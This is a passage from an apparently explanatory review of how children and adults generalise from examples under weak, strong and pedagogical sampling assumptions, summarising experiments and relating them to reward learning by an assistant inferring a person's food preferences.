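People in both conditions ended up with the same three examples, so a simple account based on comparing pictures can't explain why their answers differed. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that memory and perception don't straightforwardly explain this result either. Attention could still play some part, because a person who has to choose two objects has more reason to look at the alternatives. The experiment also can't separate strong sampling from pedagogical sampling, because if "wug" covered every colour, a teacher would have been unlikely to show three blue wugs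 whether they picked wugs at random or to make the meaning clear.

Children also seem to notice whether someone meant to show them something. Lewis and Frank cite an experiment by Bonawitz and colleagues in which a knowledgeable teacher demonstrated a toy's main function to some children, while others saw the same function happen by accident. The children who were taught discovered fewer of the toy's other functions, as if they assumed that a teacher would have shown them anything else worth knowing.

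### Infants and a box of balls

In *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) tested infants aged 13 to 18 months (average 15 months). Each infant saw a box with a window in the front. Depending on the condition, the box held 12 blue balls and 4 yellow ones, or 4 blue and 12 yellow. The experimenter took blue balls from a hidden compartment and squeezed them to make them squeak. She then gave the infant a yellow ball, which didn't squeak, and the researchers counted how often the infant squeezed it in 30 seconds. The yellow ball had a wooden handle, so an infant who didn't expect a squeak could bang it instead.

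The window let the infants see the mix of balls the experimenter was drawing from. Three blue balls from a mostly blue box could easily be chance, but three from a mostly yellow box suggest that the experimenter was picking blue balls on purpose, and an infant might conclude that only the blue ones squeak.

| Box | What the experimenter did | Infants who squeezed | Average squeezes | Model's ratio |
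|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly blue | Took out three blue balls | 80% | 2.53 | 0.59 |
| Mostly yellow | Took out three blue balls | 33% | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Mostly yellow | Took out three blue balls (new infants) | 38% | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Mostly yellow | Took out one blue ball | 82% | 2.12 | 0.40 |
| Mostly yellow | Took out one blue ball and squeezed it longer | 82% | 2.41 | 0.40 |
| Mostly yellow | Took out two blue balls | 47% | 1.35 | 0.12 |
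| Mostly yellow | Shook out three blue balls | 76% | 3.53 | 1.00 |
| Mostly blue | Searched for three blue balls | 73% | 2.13 | 0.42 |

In the first experiment, infants squeezed the yellow ball much less when the blue balls came from the mostly yellow box than when they came from the other box. In the second, 82% squeezed the yellow ball after seeing a single blue ball taken from the mostly yellow box, so infants were not simply unwilling to generalise from a rare kind of ball to a common one. The second experiment also tested whether watching a lot of squeaking made infants lose interest in yellow balls. When the experimenter squeezed one blue ball six times, as many squeezes as infants in the three-ball condition saw, 82% still squeezed the yellow ball. In the third experiment, two blue balls gave a result between those for one ball and three.

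In the fourth experiment, the experimenter turned the mostly yellow box upside down and shook it until three blue balls fell out. The infants saw the same three balls come from the same mixture, but the experimenter was visibly not choosing them, and 76% squeezed the yellow ball. In the fifth, she peered into the mostly blue box, took about twice as long over each ball and said "Aha, here it is, look!" Most infants still squeezed the yellow ball. If every ball squeaked, even someone looking for squeaky balls would often draw three blue ones from that box.

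In the fourth experiment, the yellow ball fell out of the box, which may have excited the infants more than having the experimenter place it in front of them, as in the first three. The fifth experiment makes this weakness less worrying, because the yellow ball fell out there too and the infants squeezed no more than those who saw an ordinary draw from the same box. With only 15 to 17 infants in each condition, none of these percentages is very precise.

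### Do infants assume strong sampling or infer it?

Gweon and colleagues explain the results with a model that infers the squeaky property and the sampling process together. Let β be the fraction of blue balls in the box, n the number of blue balls the infant sees, and α the infant's initial probability that the experimenter is picking only squeaky balls. If every ball squeaks, picking squeaky balls is no different from picking at random, and the chance of n blue balls is βⁿ. If only the blue ones squeak, a selective experimenter is certain to take blue balls, while a random one does so with probability βⁿ. Dividing the first chance by the second gives

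L = βⁿ / (α + (1 − α)βⁿ).

A low L means the balls are evidence that the yellow ones don't squeak. Under weak sampling (α = 0), L is 1 for every box and every number of balls, while under strong sampling (α = 1), L is βⁿ. The ratios in the table use α = 0.5, except for the shaken box (α = 0) and the deliberate search (α = 1). With three blue balls from the mostly yellow box, βⁿ is about 0.016 and L is 0.03, so the evidence favours "only blue balls squeak" by more than 30 to 1.

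Across the eight conditions, the model's ratios had a correlation of 0.97 with the average number of squeezes. A version that assumed strong sampling whenever the experimenter gave no clear cue reached 0.92, and one that assumed weak sampling did not correlate with the results. Eight averages are too few to choose between the first two models, so infants may expect people to choose selectively from the start, or they may work out from the balls whether somebody did. Either way, they seem to drop the assumption of strong sampling when they see the box being shaken. Gweon and colleagues add that an infant might also think the experimenter was trying to teach, which would lead to much the same behaviour in this task.

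A feature-adding account has difficulty explaining these results, because three blue balls have the same features whichever box they come from. Spencer and colleagues concede that memory and perception don't readily explain why the mixture in the box matters. The ball experiments and the comparison between teacher and learner are therefore stronger evidence that young learners are sensitive to sampling than the better-known Dalmatian experiments.

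Children can apply the same reasoning to what somebody likes. Gweon and colleagues describe work by Kushnir, Xu and Wellman in which preschoolers watched a person take objects from a collection. The children assumed that the person preferred that kind of object if the objects taken were unrepresentative of the collection, but not if they were representative.

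## Do adults generalise as if examples were strongly sampled?

Adults sometimes generalise as if examples were strongly sampled, but usually less than the size principle predicts. Much of the evidence comes from property induction, a task in which people learn that certain animals have an unfamiliar property and judge whether another animal has it too. For example, they might learn that lions have sesamoid bones and judge whether raccoons do. Few people know the answer, so they have to rely on the examples.

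Under strong sampling, learning that house cats and tigers have sesamoid bones, as well as lions, should make people less confident that raccoons have them, because three cats in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if most mammals had these bones. Under weak sampling, the extra cats should make people slightly more confident about raccoons, because they rule out very narrow hypotheses such as "only lions".

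Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, tested these predictions on 41 students in three groups. All the groups compared the same pairs of arguments about raccoons and rated which was stronger. In each pair, one argument was based on a single animal and the other on that animal and two similar ones. The strong-sampling group read that the facts came from a book with a section for each property, and that someone had opened the relevant section at random pages. The weak-sampling group read that someone had picked an animal, checked it for the property, and then picked another. The third group read nothing about where the facts came from.

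The strong-sampling group preferred the single animal in 30% of the pairs, compared with 13.5% for the weak-sampling group, so the instructions had some effect. But even the strong-sampling group preferred the three animals more often, choosing them in 43% of the pairs and rating the rest as equal. The group with no information about sampling preferred the three animals in 66% of the pairs, close to the weak-sampling group's 73%.

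Fernbach suggests that most people judge such arguments quickly and intuitively by similarity, and that only a minority make the effort to reason about where the facts came from. The design may also have encouraged intuitive judgements, since an argument with three facts looks better supported than an argument with one when the two are side by side. The percentages are rough because each group had only 13 or 14 people.

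### How much do people narrow?

Navarro and colleagues looked for the narrowing in a task that didn't put rival arguments side by side. In one of three problems, 22 undergraduates judged whether a food-poisoning bacterium would survive at various temperatures. Dots on a scale marked temperatures at which it had survived in an experiment. The students answered 24 questions, then answered them again after seeing more dots, and once more after a third set. The other two problems concerned the soil acidity that produces cream-coloured flowers and the hours at which a bandicoot, a small nocturnal marsupial, looks for food.

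The new dots often left one end of the range unchanged. If people assume strong sampling, their estimates beyond that end should fall. The estimates fell by an average of 2.3 percentage points. This drop was small but probably real, since it appeared in 17 of the 22 students.

Navarro and colleagues' formulas show roughly how large the drop could have been. Suppose the examples run from 30 to 60 on a scale of 100, and the learner starts with no preference between ranges. Under strong sampling, the average estimate for values above 60 is 33% after three examples, 24% after five and 11% after ten. Under weak sampling, it stays at 50%. The students' problems used other ranges, so the comparison is only approximate, but drops of about 10 points are much larger than the one the students showed.

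A second experiment tested whether a story about how the examples were chosen would change people's sampling assumptions. Twenty people imagined exploring the tropics, with background music and pith helmets. Eight read that a local guide, who would presumably choose only fruit that tasted good, had given them delicious fruit. The other twelve read that they had gathered the fruit themselves, more or less at random. Some of the problems involved birds or leaves instead. Estimates fell by an average of 3.0 points as examples accumulated, and the story made almost no difference to θ, the probability that a person treats an example as strongly sampled.

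Navarro and colleagues thought the story might have been too subtle. The groups were also so small that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Can a clearer story change people's assumptions?

Vong, Hendrickson and colleagues (2013), in *The role of sampling assumptions in generalization with multiple categories*, returned to the bacteria problem with a more direct story and a much larger sample. Some people read that scientists had selected temperatures at which they found the bacteria alive, while others read that an automated process had tested the bacteria at various temperatures. Among the 203 people included in the analysis, those who read about the scientists generalised less widely and had higher estimated values of θ.

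This suggests that a story can be enough to make people assume strong sampling. If the story about the scientists did this, people's estimates should have kept falling as they saw more examples. But when the number of examples rose from three to six, the fall was too small to be statistically reliable. People may have been slow to update, or the story may simply have made them expect a narrower range from the start.

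Vong and colleagues then gave 47 more people the story about the scientists and many more examples. This time the estimates fell considerably, as strong sampling predicts. But nobody in this follow-up read the story about the automated process, so it doesn't show that the story about the scientists caused the drop.

### Why do filler items help?

Other experiments supported the cover story with extra items that fitted it. In *Leaping to conclusions*, Ransom, Perfors and Navarro (2016) told 538 people that grizzly bears produce a certain hormone and asked whether lions do too. People could revise their answer after learning that black bears also produce it. One group was told that earlier players had chosen the second animal as a helpful example. Another group drew a card from a face-down deck, which showed whether some animal had the property.

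Between the questions of interest, both groups answered filler questions that fitted their story. After learning that eagles have more than one fovea (a spot of sharp vision in the eye), the first group learned that hawks do too, while the second learned that tortoises don't. Two further groups answered the fillers without a story, to test whether the fillers alone would have an effect.

The black bears made people less confident about lions when the story and fillers suggested helpful choices, and more confident when the story and fillers suggested random ones. Ransom and colleagues also report that responses shifted gradually from one pattern to the other across the four groups, as they would if θ varied by degrees.

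The fillers probably helped because people could see evidence of how the examples were sampled, instead of only being told in a story. Someone who picks only animals with the property would never pick a tortoise that lacks it, so one such filler rules out pure strong sampling. The tropical experiment had no such evidence, because every fruit was tasty, even for the people who had supposedly gathered it at random. If half the fruit in the area were tasty, ten random picks would all be tasty only about once in a thousand tries.

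This can't be the whole explanation, because Vong and colleagues also showed only positive examples and their story still had an effect. A clear story and a large sample may be enough to reveal some difference, and the fillers may make it bigger. Fillers might also simply get people used to thinking about birds of prey or bears as a group.

Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019), in *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, combined a story with fillers to study how people use variety in examples. People are usually more willing to extend a property to all mammals if they learn that dogs, rats and whales have it than if they learn that rabbits, raccoons and squirrels do. Strong sampling should make this difference larger. If the only examples are dogs and wolves, and there are 36 species of canine and 5,000 of mammal, strong sampling favours "canines" over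 "mammals" by almost 20,000 to 1, while weak sampling supports both equally. If the examples are dogs and koalas, "canines" is ruled out and the sampling assumption hardly matters.

Hayes and colleagues tested 184 people, who rated each conclusion from 1 to 7. Varied examples mattered more in the strong-sampling group, which was also more cautious overall, with an average rating of 4.33 compared with 5.23 in the weak-sampling group. Both results match the prediction.

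However, the strong-sampling instructions described the examples as "deliberately chosen to best illustrate the variety of living things" with the property. That goes beyond strong sampling and is closer to pedagogical sampling. It gives people an obvious reason to infer a narrow property from a narrow set of examples. The experiment therefore shows that people care why they are seeing particular examples, but not that they would draw the same conclusion from a random draw.

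### When does a missing sentence count as evidence?

Children learning English hear both "I gave her the hat" and "I gave the hat to her". They also hear "I donated a hat to the shop", but not "I donated the shop a hat", and adults rarely tell them that this sentence is wrong. Its absence is evidence against it if children assume that they hear a fair sample of correct sentences, but not if they only learn whether particular sentences are right or wrong.

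*Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning* (Hsu and Griffiths, 2016) tested whether adults treat the absence of a sentence form as evidence against it. Participants learned an invented language with four verbs and three possible word orders. One verb appeared 18 times in the first order and never in the second. If speakers used both orders equally often for that verb, the chance of hearing only the first in 18 sentences would be 1 in 262,144.

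All 22 participants saw the same 96 sentences, with the same information about which were correct. In the strong-sampling group, a cartoon adult spoke the correct sentences and a cartoon child spoke the incorrect ones. In the weak-sampling group, people guessed whether each sentence was correct and then learned the answer. Most of the weak-sampling group later accepted the missing combination, but the strong-sampling group overwhelmingly rejected it. Hsu and Griffiths found a similar difference among 50 people learning a language with more flexible verbs, and among 80 people learning when they could shorten a word.

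The weak-sampling group had noticed the gap. When they wrote their own sentences in the first experiment, they put the verb in the missing order only 20% of the time, which was not reliably more often than the strong-sampling group did. They seem to have learned how speakers usually used the verb without concluding that the other order was wrong. An assistant could likewise learn from the woman's dinners to expect her to order dal tonight, without concluding that she would refuse risotto.

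There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, the strong-sampling group was stricter in general. One verb allowed two orders, and this group accepted them only 68% and 72% of the time, while the weak-sampling group always accepted both. The adult and child speakers may therefore have made people suspicious of flexible verbs, although statistical tests indicated that acceptance dropped more for the missing combination than for the others. Second, the strong-sampling group had heard incorrect sentences, which a pure strong-sampling learner wouldn't need. When Hsu and Griffiths removed these in a further experiment, the difference between the groups was in the same direction but only marginally significant.

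### Can more examples widen a category?

In the tasks so far, people learned about one property or one set of correct sentences. Many real decisions involve choosing between categories, where extra examples can have the opposite effect. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, showed people rectangles containing a vertical line. In one category, called "Wuggams" for some people, the line might be towards the left. People saw either four or twelve Wuggams, always spanning the same range. In the first experiment, 382 people also saw four members of a second category, "Blickets", with lines towards the right. In the second, 300 people saw only the Wuggams.

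The table shows how eight extra Wuggams changed people's willingness to call an object a Wuggam when its line fell between the two categories, outside the range they had seen.

| Categories shown | How people answered | Change with eight extra examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Chose a category | Up 7.4 points |
| Two | Rated the probability | Up 2.0 points (not reliable) |
| One | Answered yes or no | Down 13.3 points |
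| One | Rated the probability | Down 12.4 points |

With one category, people narrowed their generalisations as strong sampling predicts, and by much more than Navarro and colleagues' students had. With two categories, people did not narrow them, and those who had to choose a category extended the larger one further.

A plausible reason is that the number of examples can also indicate how common each category is. If someone picks objects at random and then labels them, twelve Wuggams and four Blickets suggest that Wuggams are three times as common, so a borderline object is more likely to be a Wuggam. But if someone takes eight more Wuggams from a catalogue of Wuggams, the extra examples don't show how common Wuggams are.

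Hendrickson and colleagues tested this explanation on another 298 people, all of whom saw both categories. When people were told that the experimenters had picked all the objects at random from a catalogue, seeing twelve Wuggams instead of four widened the category. The extra eight had no effect when people were told that a helpful teacher had chosen them. So the teacher story stopped people from treating the numbers as evidence of how common Wuggams were, but it didn't make them narrow the category, which they would have done if they had fully assumed strong sampling.

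Vong and colleagues also used a version of their problem with two types of bacteria, and in that version people did generalise more narrowly when given many more examples. But the researchers added examples to both categories and asked about only one, which may have led people to treat the task as a one-category problem.

The number of categories could matter when people show what they want. A list of favourite dinners is a single category, whereas a woman who sorts her meals into "would order again" and "wouldn't" has produced two. If Hendrickson and colleagues' result carries over, adding more vegetarian Indian meals to the "would order again" pile could make an observer more confident that she would accept a borderline dish, while adding the same meals to a plain list of favourites would make the observer less confident.

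### Learning moral rules from examples

None of these experiments is about what people value. The closest work is on how people learn moral rules. Suppose a girl sees her father scold her brother for carrying mud into the kitchen. The rule might be "don't bring mud into the kitchen", or it might be "don't let there be mud in the kitchen", which would also forbid walking past mud that the dog left. The first is an act-based rule, which forbids causing an outcome but not allowing it. The second is closer to a utilitarian rule, which applies to the outcome however it comes about.

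In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue that the size principle can explain why children would settle on a narrow, act-based rule from little and ambiguous evidence. An act-based rule might forbid carrying mud inside, while a broader rule would also forbid allowing mud to stay there. If a girl assumes that the violations she sees are a random sample of what the rule forbids, each scolding for carrying in mud favours the act-based rule. This account is an alternative to two better-known explanations, which attribute such moral distinctions to emotion or to an innate moral grammar.

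The main experimental finding in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) is that participants inferred an act-based rule after a single example of a violation in which someone intentionally caused the outcome.

The size principle may not explain this by itself. Suppose the broader rule forbids twice as many things as the act-based one, and the girl initially considers them equally likely. One scolding raises the probability of the act-based rule only from 50% to 67%, and five scoldings raise it to 97%. Someone who is confident after one example must either think the broader rule covers far more cases or have favoured act-based rules from the start.

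Ayars and Nichols consider two sources for this preference. People may have an innate bias towards act-based rules, or they may have learned that most rules are act-based and so expect the next one to be. Ayars and Nichols argue for the second explanation. Nichols's *Rational rules* includes it in a broader account of how people could acquire moral rules through ordinary statistical learning. In Bayesian terms, both explanations are about the prior, so the single-violation result doesn't show that people assume strong sampling. A better test would show people more violations of the same kind and see whether they become more confident, or vary what people are told about how the violations were chosen.

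The girl's evidence may also be a poor sample of what the rule forbids. Parents easily notice a boy walking in with muddy boots, but they may never find out who left the dog's mud on the floor. If so, they would mostly scold people for bringing mud in, even if they want the kitchen kept clean. A household robot that assumed strong sampling when learning from those scoldings would learn to wipe its wheels but not to clean up the dog's mud.

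### How much do people differ?

Averages hide large differences between people. Navarro and colleagues estimated θ separately for each student and each problem. On the bacteria problem, the best estimate was 0.02 for one student and 0.47 for another. Their answers were similar after three examples, because the student with the higher θ had started by expecting a wider range, but diverged with more examples. If two people with those values of θ started with the assistant's priors and saw the woman's three vegetarian Indian dinners, the first would give the mushroom risotto a 72% chance of being welcome and the second 6.5%.

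Some people didn't narrow their generalisations at all (θ = 0), while the best estimate of θ for others was 1. Hayes and colleagues found a similar split. Most people in their strong-sampling group responded strongly to the variety of the examples, but around 30% responded little or not at all. These people may have disbelieved the instructions, known less about animals, or considered different hypotheses.

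The same person can also assume different things in different tasks. Navarro and colleagues gave the same 22 students three problems. Most students had low values of θ for the bacteria and soil problems, but higher values were more common for the bandicoot problem. The bandicoot problem started with one example and went up to three and then five, while the others included a step from five to ten. The tropical experiment suggested that this pattern of numbers affected θ more than the story did, though the evidence was borderline.

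Without instructions, people's sampling assumptions may also depend on the subject. Fernbach's students behaved much like weak samplers when they read nothing about where the facts came from. Hsu and Griffiths suggest that strong sampling may be the default for language, at least in the laboratory, which would make sense because people usually learn a language from those who speak it. Hayes and colleagues think most adults may also default to strong sampling when reasoning about animals, since many experiments find that the variety of examples matters even without instructions about sampling. But their simulations show that variety should matter somewhat under weak sampling too, so those experiments don't settle the question.

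A designer could not rely on an average θ to predict how people will interpret examples. At θ = 0.2, the risotto's chance after three dinners is 21%, which is far from either student's answer above. Estimating θ once for each person would help, but the estimate could become wrong if that person moved from a list of favourites to a choice between two piles, or learned that someone had picked the examples at random.

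## How do people choose examples when they know someone is learning?

In the experiments so far, people learned from examples that somebody else had picked. With a value learner, the woman picks the examples and the assistant learns from them. If she knows the assistant is learning, she may pick dishes that help it guess correctly, as pedagogical sampling assumes.

Shafto and colleagues describe this with two equations. The first is the probability that a teacher who wants to convey hypothesis h will show the examples d:

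Teacher(d | h) ∝ Learner(h | d)ᵅ

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and Learner(h | d) is how strongly the learner would believe h after seeing d. The exponent α (alpha) measures how hard the teacher tries to help. At α = 0, she picks at random from the examples that fit h, which is strong sampling if she can show only things she wants. As α grows, she gets closer to always picking the most helpful examples. The second equation is Bayes' rule for a learner who knows that the teacher chooses this way:

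Learner(h | d) = Teacher(d | h) P(h) / Σ Teacher(d | h′) P(h′)

Each equation depends on the other, so Shafto and colleagues start with random draws and apply the equations in turn until the numbers stop changing. They claim only that people may reach roughly the same result, not that people go through these steps in their heads.

### A worked example with three dishes

Suppose the only dishes are dal, risotto and lamb. The woman either is a vegetarian or eats anything, and the assistant considers these equally likely. She can show it one dish she likes. If she picks at random, a vegetarian shows dal half the time and someone who eats anything shows it a third of the time. Seeing dal therefore raises the probability that she is a vegetarian from 50% to 60%.

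If she eats anything and wants the assistant to know it, showing dal or risotto would leave the assistant only 40% sure of the truth, while lamb would make it certain. With α = 1, she chooses in proportion to how sure each dish would make the assistant, so she shows lamb with probability 1/(0.4 + 0.4 + 1), or 56%. Someone who eats anything now shows dal only 22% of the time, so when an assistant that expects this sees dal, its belief in "vegetarian" rises further, to 69%.

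| Stage | Chance she shows lamb if she eats anything | Belief in "vegetarian" after dal |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 33% | 60% |
| One round of reasoning | 56% | 69% |
| Two rounds | 62% | 72% |
| Once the numbers settle | 67% | 75% |

The equations also have a solution in which a person who eats anything always shows lamb, so a person who shows dal must be a vegetarian. The person and the assistant could misunderstand each other if they settled on different solutions.

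Under strong sampling, the probability of an example depends only on what the person giving it wants, while under pedagogical sampling it also depends on what else the learner might believe. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compares showing 2, 2 and 2 with showing 2, 18 and 202 as ways to teach "even numbers". Random draws with replacement would produce either set equally often, but a teacher would avoid the first because it suggests "the number 2".

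### Do people choose helpful examples?

Shafto and colleagues tested their model with three teaching tasks, using α = 1 throughout. In one, 18 undergraduates saw rectangles on a screen and clicked on two points to help an imagined learner find each rectangle. The computer marked each point as inside or outside. Two points in opposite corners rule out more alternatives than any other pair of inside points. After adjusting for area, 87% of the inside points were in the corners, whereas random clicks would have put 50% there. Of the outside points, 97% were in the nearest of three bands around the rectangle.

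In another task, 28 students looked at 27 cards, each showing a line, and picked three to teach someone how the lengths varied. About half chose one short, one medium and one long line. Three cards drawn at random would include one of each about 18% of the time. The pedagogical model fitted the choices much better than strong sampling, although many people chose some other combination.

In the third task, which was about cause and effect, thirty students chose two events to switch on to teach how three made-up events were connected. For example, if two events could each cause the third, the most informative choice was to switch on each cause once. The model's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.94 to 0.97, though each correlation covered only six possible pairs.

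The line task also distinguished strong from pedagogical sampling in learners. Another 84 people saw three of the cards and judged which other lengths belonged to the category. They generalised less broadly if they believed a teacher had picked the cards than if they believed the cards were a random sample. Strong sampling can't explain this difference, because the cards came from the category in both cases.

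These results support the pedagogical model in tasks where the teacher can easily see what the learner has to work out. They are weaker evidence about how people would teach their own tastes, which they may never have tried to put into words.

### Showing a task and doing it

Teaching can also change how a person carries out a task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, imagine a robot that watches a woman walk to a goal and tries to learn whether it may walk on the grass. It already knows that pavement is fine. If grass is allowed, she is equally likely to take either route when she just wants to get there, but she will walk on the grass when she is teaching. Suppose the robot initially thinks there is a 50% chance that grass is forbidden. Seeing her take the pavement should raise this to 67% if she is just walking, but to 100% if she is teaching.

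Ho and colleagues tested whether people behave differently when they teach. In their first experiment, 59 people moved across a grid to one of three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and the other earned it by showing a partner which goal was right. Arriving at a goal is enough to identify it, yet the second group more often took a route that distinguished the goal from the other two early on. They averaged about 1.8 such routes out of 3, compared with 1.1 for the first group.

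In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or dangerous, and people lost two points each time they stepped on a dangerous one. All the participants knew which colours were safe. The "Do" group earned points for their own moves. The "Show" group did too, but they knew that another person would watch their path and then cross a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards the Show participant's bonus.

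| Average behaviour | Do | Show |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first | 82% | 87% |
| Returns to an earlier tile | 0.10 | 1.38 |

People in the Do group took efficient routes. Those in the Show group went out of their way to cross several safe colours, stayed on them when they could have used white tiles, and sometimes walked back and forth between two safe colours. Ho and colleagues modelled this by applying the teaching equation to paths. In their model, the teacher favours paths that would convince an observer of the true rewards if the observer assumed the teacher was simply doing the task. This model fitted the Show group better, while a model of ordinary planning fitted the Do group better.

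Walking back and forth is a strange way to reach a goal, so the observer has to realise that the demonstrator means something by it. In other work, Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that communicative demonstrations depend on both people understanding that the demonstrator is trying to convey something as well as perform the act. The demonstrator can then communicate through pauses, repetition and exaggeration. A learner without that understanding might think the demonstrator was lost, or particularly liked those two colours. Even so, a standard inverse reinforcement learning program recovered the rewards more accurately from the Show group's paths. Milli and Dragan later used the same data to test simulated robots that made the right or wrong assumption about the person.

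People gave up little by showing in this experiment, because safe tiles took away no points and the two groups earned about the same number. The woman would need much more effort to cook six dinners just to demonstrate her range. *Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, 2023) treats teaching as a balance between the learner's gain and the teacher's effort. It describes a 2018 experiment in which children showed another child how a toy worked. They demonstrated all of the toy's functions unless they had seen the other child play with a similar toy, in which case they demonstrated only some.

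A teacher may therefore leave something out of a lesson because she thinks the learner already knows it. If the woman believes the assistant has seen her order lamb, she may show it three vegetarian dishes to fill a gap in its knowledge. An assistant with no record of that order would wrongly conclude that she doesn't eat meat.

### How well do people teach?

People often choose examples that would be inefficient for their actual learner. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, in *How Do Humans Teach* (2011), asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. The participants arranged photographs along a ruler from least to most graspable and labelled each one "graspable" or "not graspable". They then held up cards for the robot and told it the labels, using as few cards as they felt necessary. They didn't know that the robot only followed movement with its gaze and learned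 nothing.

Two cards, one from each side of the dividing line, would have been enough if the robot had known that only the order along the ruler mattered. None of the 31 people started at the line, and they used about eight cards on average. Twenty began with the object they considered most graspable and six with the least graspable. Fourteen people started with examples from both ends and worked inwards, while another fourteen mostly moved along the ruler in one direction. The remaining three showed only graspable objects. All three were among the 16 people who could explain the concept in their own words, so they may have felt that a spoken rule made counterexamples unnecessary.

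Most participants said they wanted to begin with clear examples. This can be sensible if the learner doesn't know which feature matters. A robot that sees a spoon and then a sofa might infer that the answer depends on colour, price or material. Khan and colleagues analyse a learner that considers rules with a cut-off on a single feature and picks one at random from those that fit. If two cards lie just on either side of the true cut-off, few rules about graspability fit, so the learner will probably pick a rule about something irrelevant. Cards from opposite ends of the graspability scale leave more graspability rules that fit, and even an imprecise one is usually better than a rule about colour, which would be right only half the time.

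Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1 and the true cut-off is 0.5. Let c be the total range of cut-offs on irrelevant features that still fit the two cards, which averages a third for each such feature. The best position for the graspable card is then

a = (√(c² + 2c) − c + 1) / 2

and the other card should be at 1 − a. With no irrelevant features, a is 0.5, so the teacher should start at the dividing line. With nine, c averages 3 and a is 0.94, close to the end of the ruler. Further examples quickly eliminate the irrelevant features, so the teacher should then move towards the dividing line. The people who worked inwards roughly followed this pattern, but the theory doesn't explain why as many others moved along the ruler in one direction.

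In the rectangle game, by contrast, people chose examples at the edges. The difference may be that a rectangle has a sharp boundary that the teacher can see, while graspability changes gradually. Shafto and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Judith Avrahami and others that fits this explanation. People teaching categories of semicircles that were hard to tell apart near the boundary tended to choose examples well away from it. The pedagogical model predicted similar choices once it allowed for a learner who might misjudge what they saw.

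Tastes probably have blurred edges more often than sharp ones. If the woman explains what she likes by starting with the clearest cases, her first examples will come from the middle of the category. A strong-sampling assistant would treat them as a representative sample of everything she likes and infer that her tastes are narrower than they are, even though she was trying to help.

Teachers can also misjudge which hypotheses the learner is considering. The textbook chapter *Sampling assumptions* describes a 2023 study by Rosie Aboody and colleagues in which 20 people chose examples to teach a rule to 200 others. Only about half the learners fully worked out the rule. A model limited to 55 or fewer possible rules picked out the right one from 75% of the teachers' sets of examples, but with 95 possible rules, its success rate fell to 55%. The learners were probably considering rules that the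 teachers hadn't thought to rule out. A program might include far more, some of which would never occur to a person.

### Rewards and punishments as messages

People also teach by reacting to what a learner does. Because the learner picks the action and the person evaluates it, praise might simply measure how good the action was. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested this with a game about training dogs to follow a path into a house without walking through the garden.

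In the first experiment, 39 people saw 24 virtual dogs take one step each. They responded to each step on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The researchers added up the responses for a six-step loop that followed the path towards the house and returned through the garden. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people. A dog that only wanted as many treats as possible would have kept circling and never gone into the house.

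The trainers thought that dogs cared about such totals. When asked, 92% said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to getting nothing. Ho and colleagues conclude that most people used rewards to tell the dog that a step was right, rather than to give it something to maximise. But people used feedback in different ways. Seventeen generally rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another seventeen rewarded a dog for being on the path even if it was walking away from the house. Only one person gave feedback that would have suited a dog trying to maximise its rewards.

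In the second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight game days. The dog followed a script, gradually improving and then walking the loop on the last day. Twenty-four people still gave the loop a positive total reward, and the average total across the group was +0.67. As the dog improved, people gave smaller rewards for the same correct steps.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues extended this work to people training learning programs that responded to their feedback. They again found that people strongly tend to use feedback as communication. People also seem to interpret punishment as communication. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (2021), Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveys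 a message.

Her enthusiasm for the assistant's first risotto could therefore mean "yes, you've understood" rather than "this is my favourite dish". If her praise fades after the tenth, she may be tired of risotto, or she may think the assistant no longer needs telling.

### Which assumption fits which kind of evidence?

When the woman cooks for herself and isn't trying to teach anyone, her dinners depend on what she wants, but she favours dishes she especially likes, has the ingredients for and can make quickly. The Do group similarly took the efficient route and visited a narrower range of colours, although the tiles they skipped were often safe. Everyday behaviour is therefore closest to strong sampling weighted heavily towards favourites and convenient options, and a learner that ignores these weights will tend to overfit.

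Strong sampling also suits a log of her takeaway orders if the learner considers only the dishes that were on offer as possible choices, so the log should record those dishes. An app that recommends dishes complicates this, because if it showed her mostly vegetarian food based on her first few orders, her later orders partly reflect the app's prediction of what she likes.

The pedagogical sampling assumption fits best when a person is deliberately teaching the assistant, especially if she knows what it is unsure about. If she doesn't, she may choose clear cases from the middle of the category or leave out things she thinks it already knows. The assistant could help by telling her which possibilities it is considering, since she can't choose examples to rule out a hypothesis that hasn't occurred to her.

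Weak sampling fits best when someone else picks the dishes and the user labels every one. It stops fitting if she rates only the meals she feels strongly about, because her tastes then affect which labels the assistant sees. Even when she labels everything, the dog-training experiments suggest she may adjust her answers to what she thinks the assistant still needs to learn.

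## Which sampling assumption is built into common reward-learning methods?

A reader can usually identify the sampling assumption in a reward-learning method by asking who picked the items and what else the person could have done. The likelihood assigns probabilities that sum to one across the person's possible actions. If the woman could have chosen which dish to show, a hypothesis that she wants more dishes must assign each of them a lower probability, which gives the size principle. If the assistant picked the dish and she could only say yes or no, the likelihood doesn't depend on how many dishes she wants.

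### One formula for many kinds of feedback

Jeon and colleagues treat most kinds of feedback as a reward-rational choice, in which a person picks an option from a set and is more likely to pick options with higher rewards. If C is the set and r(c) is the reward of option c, then

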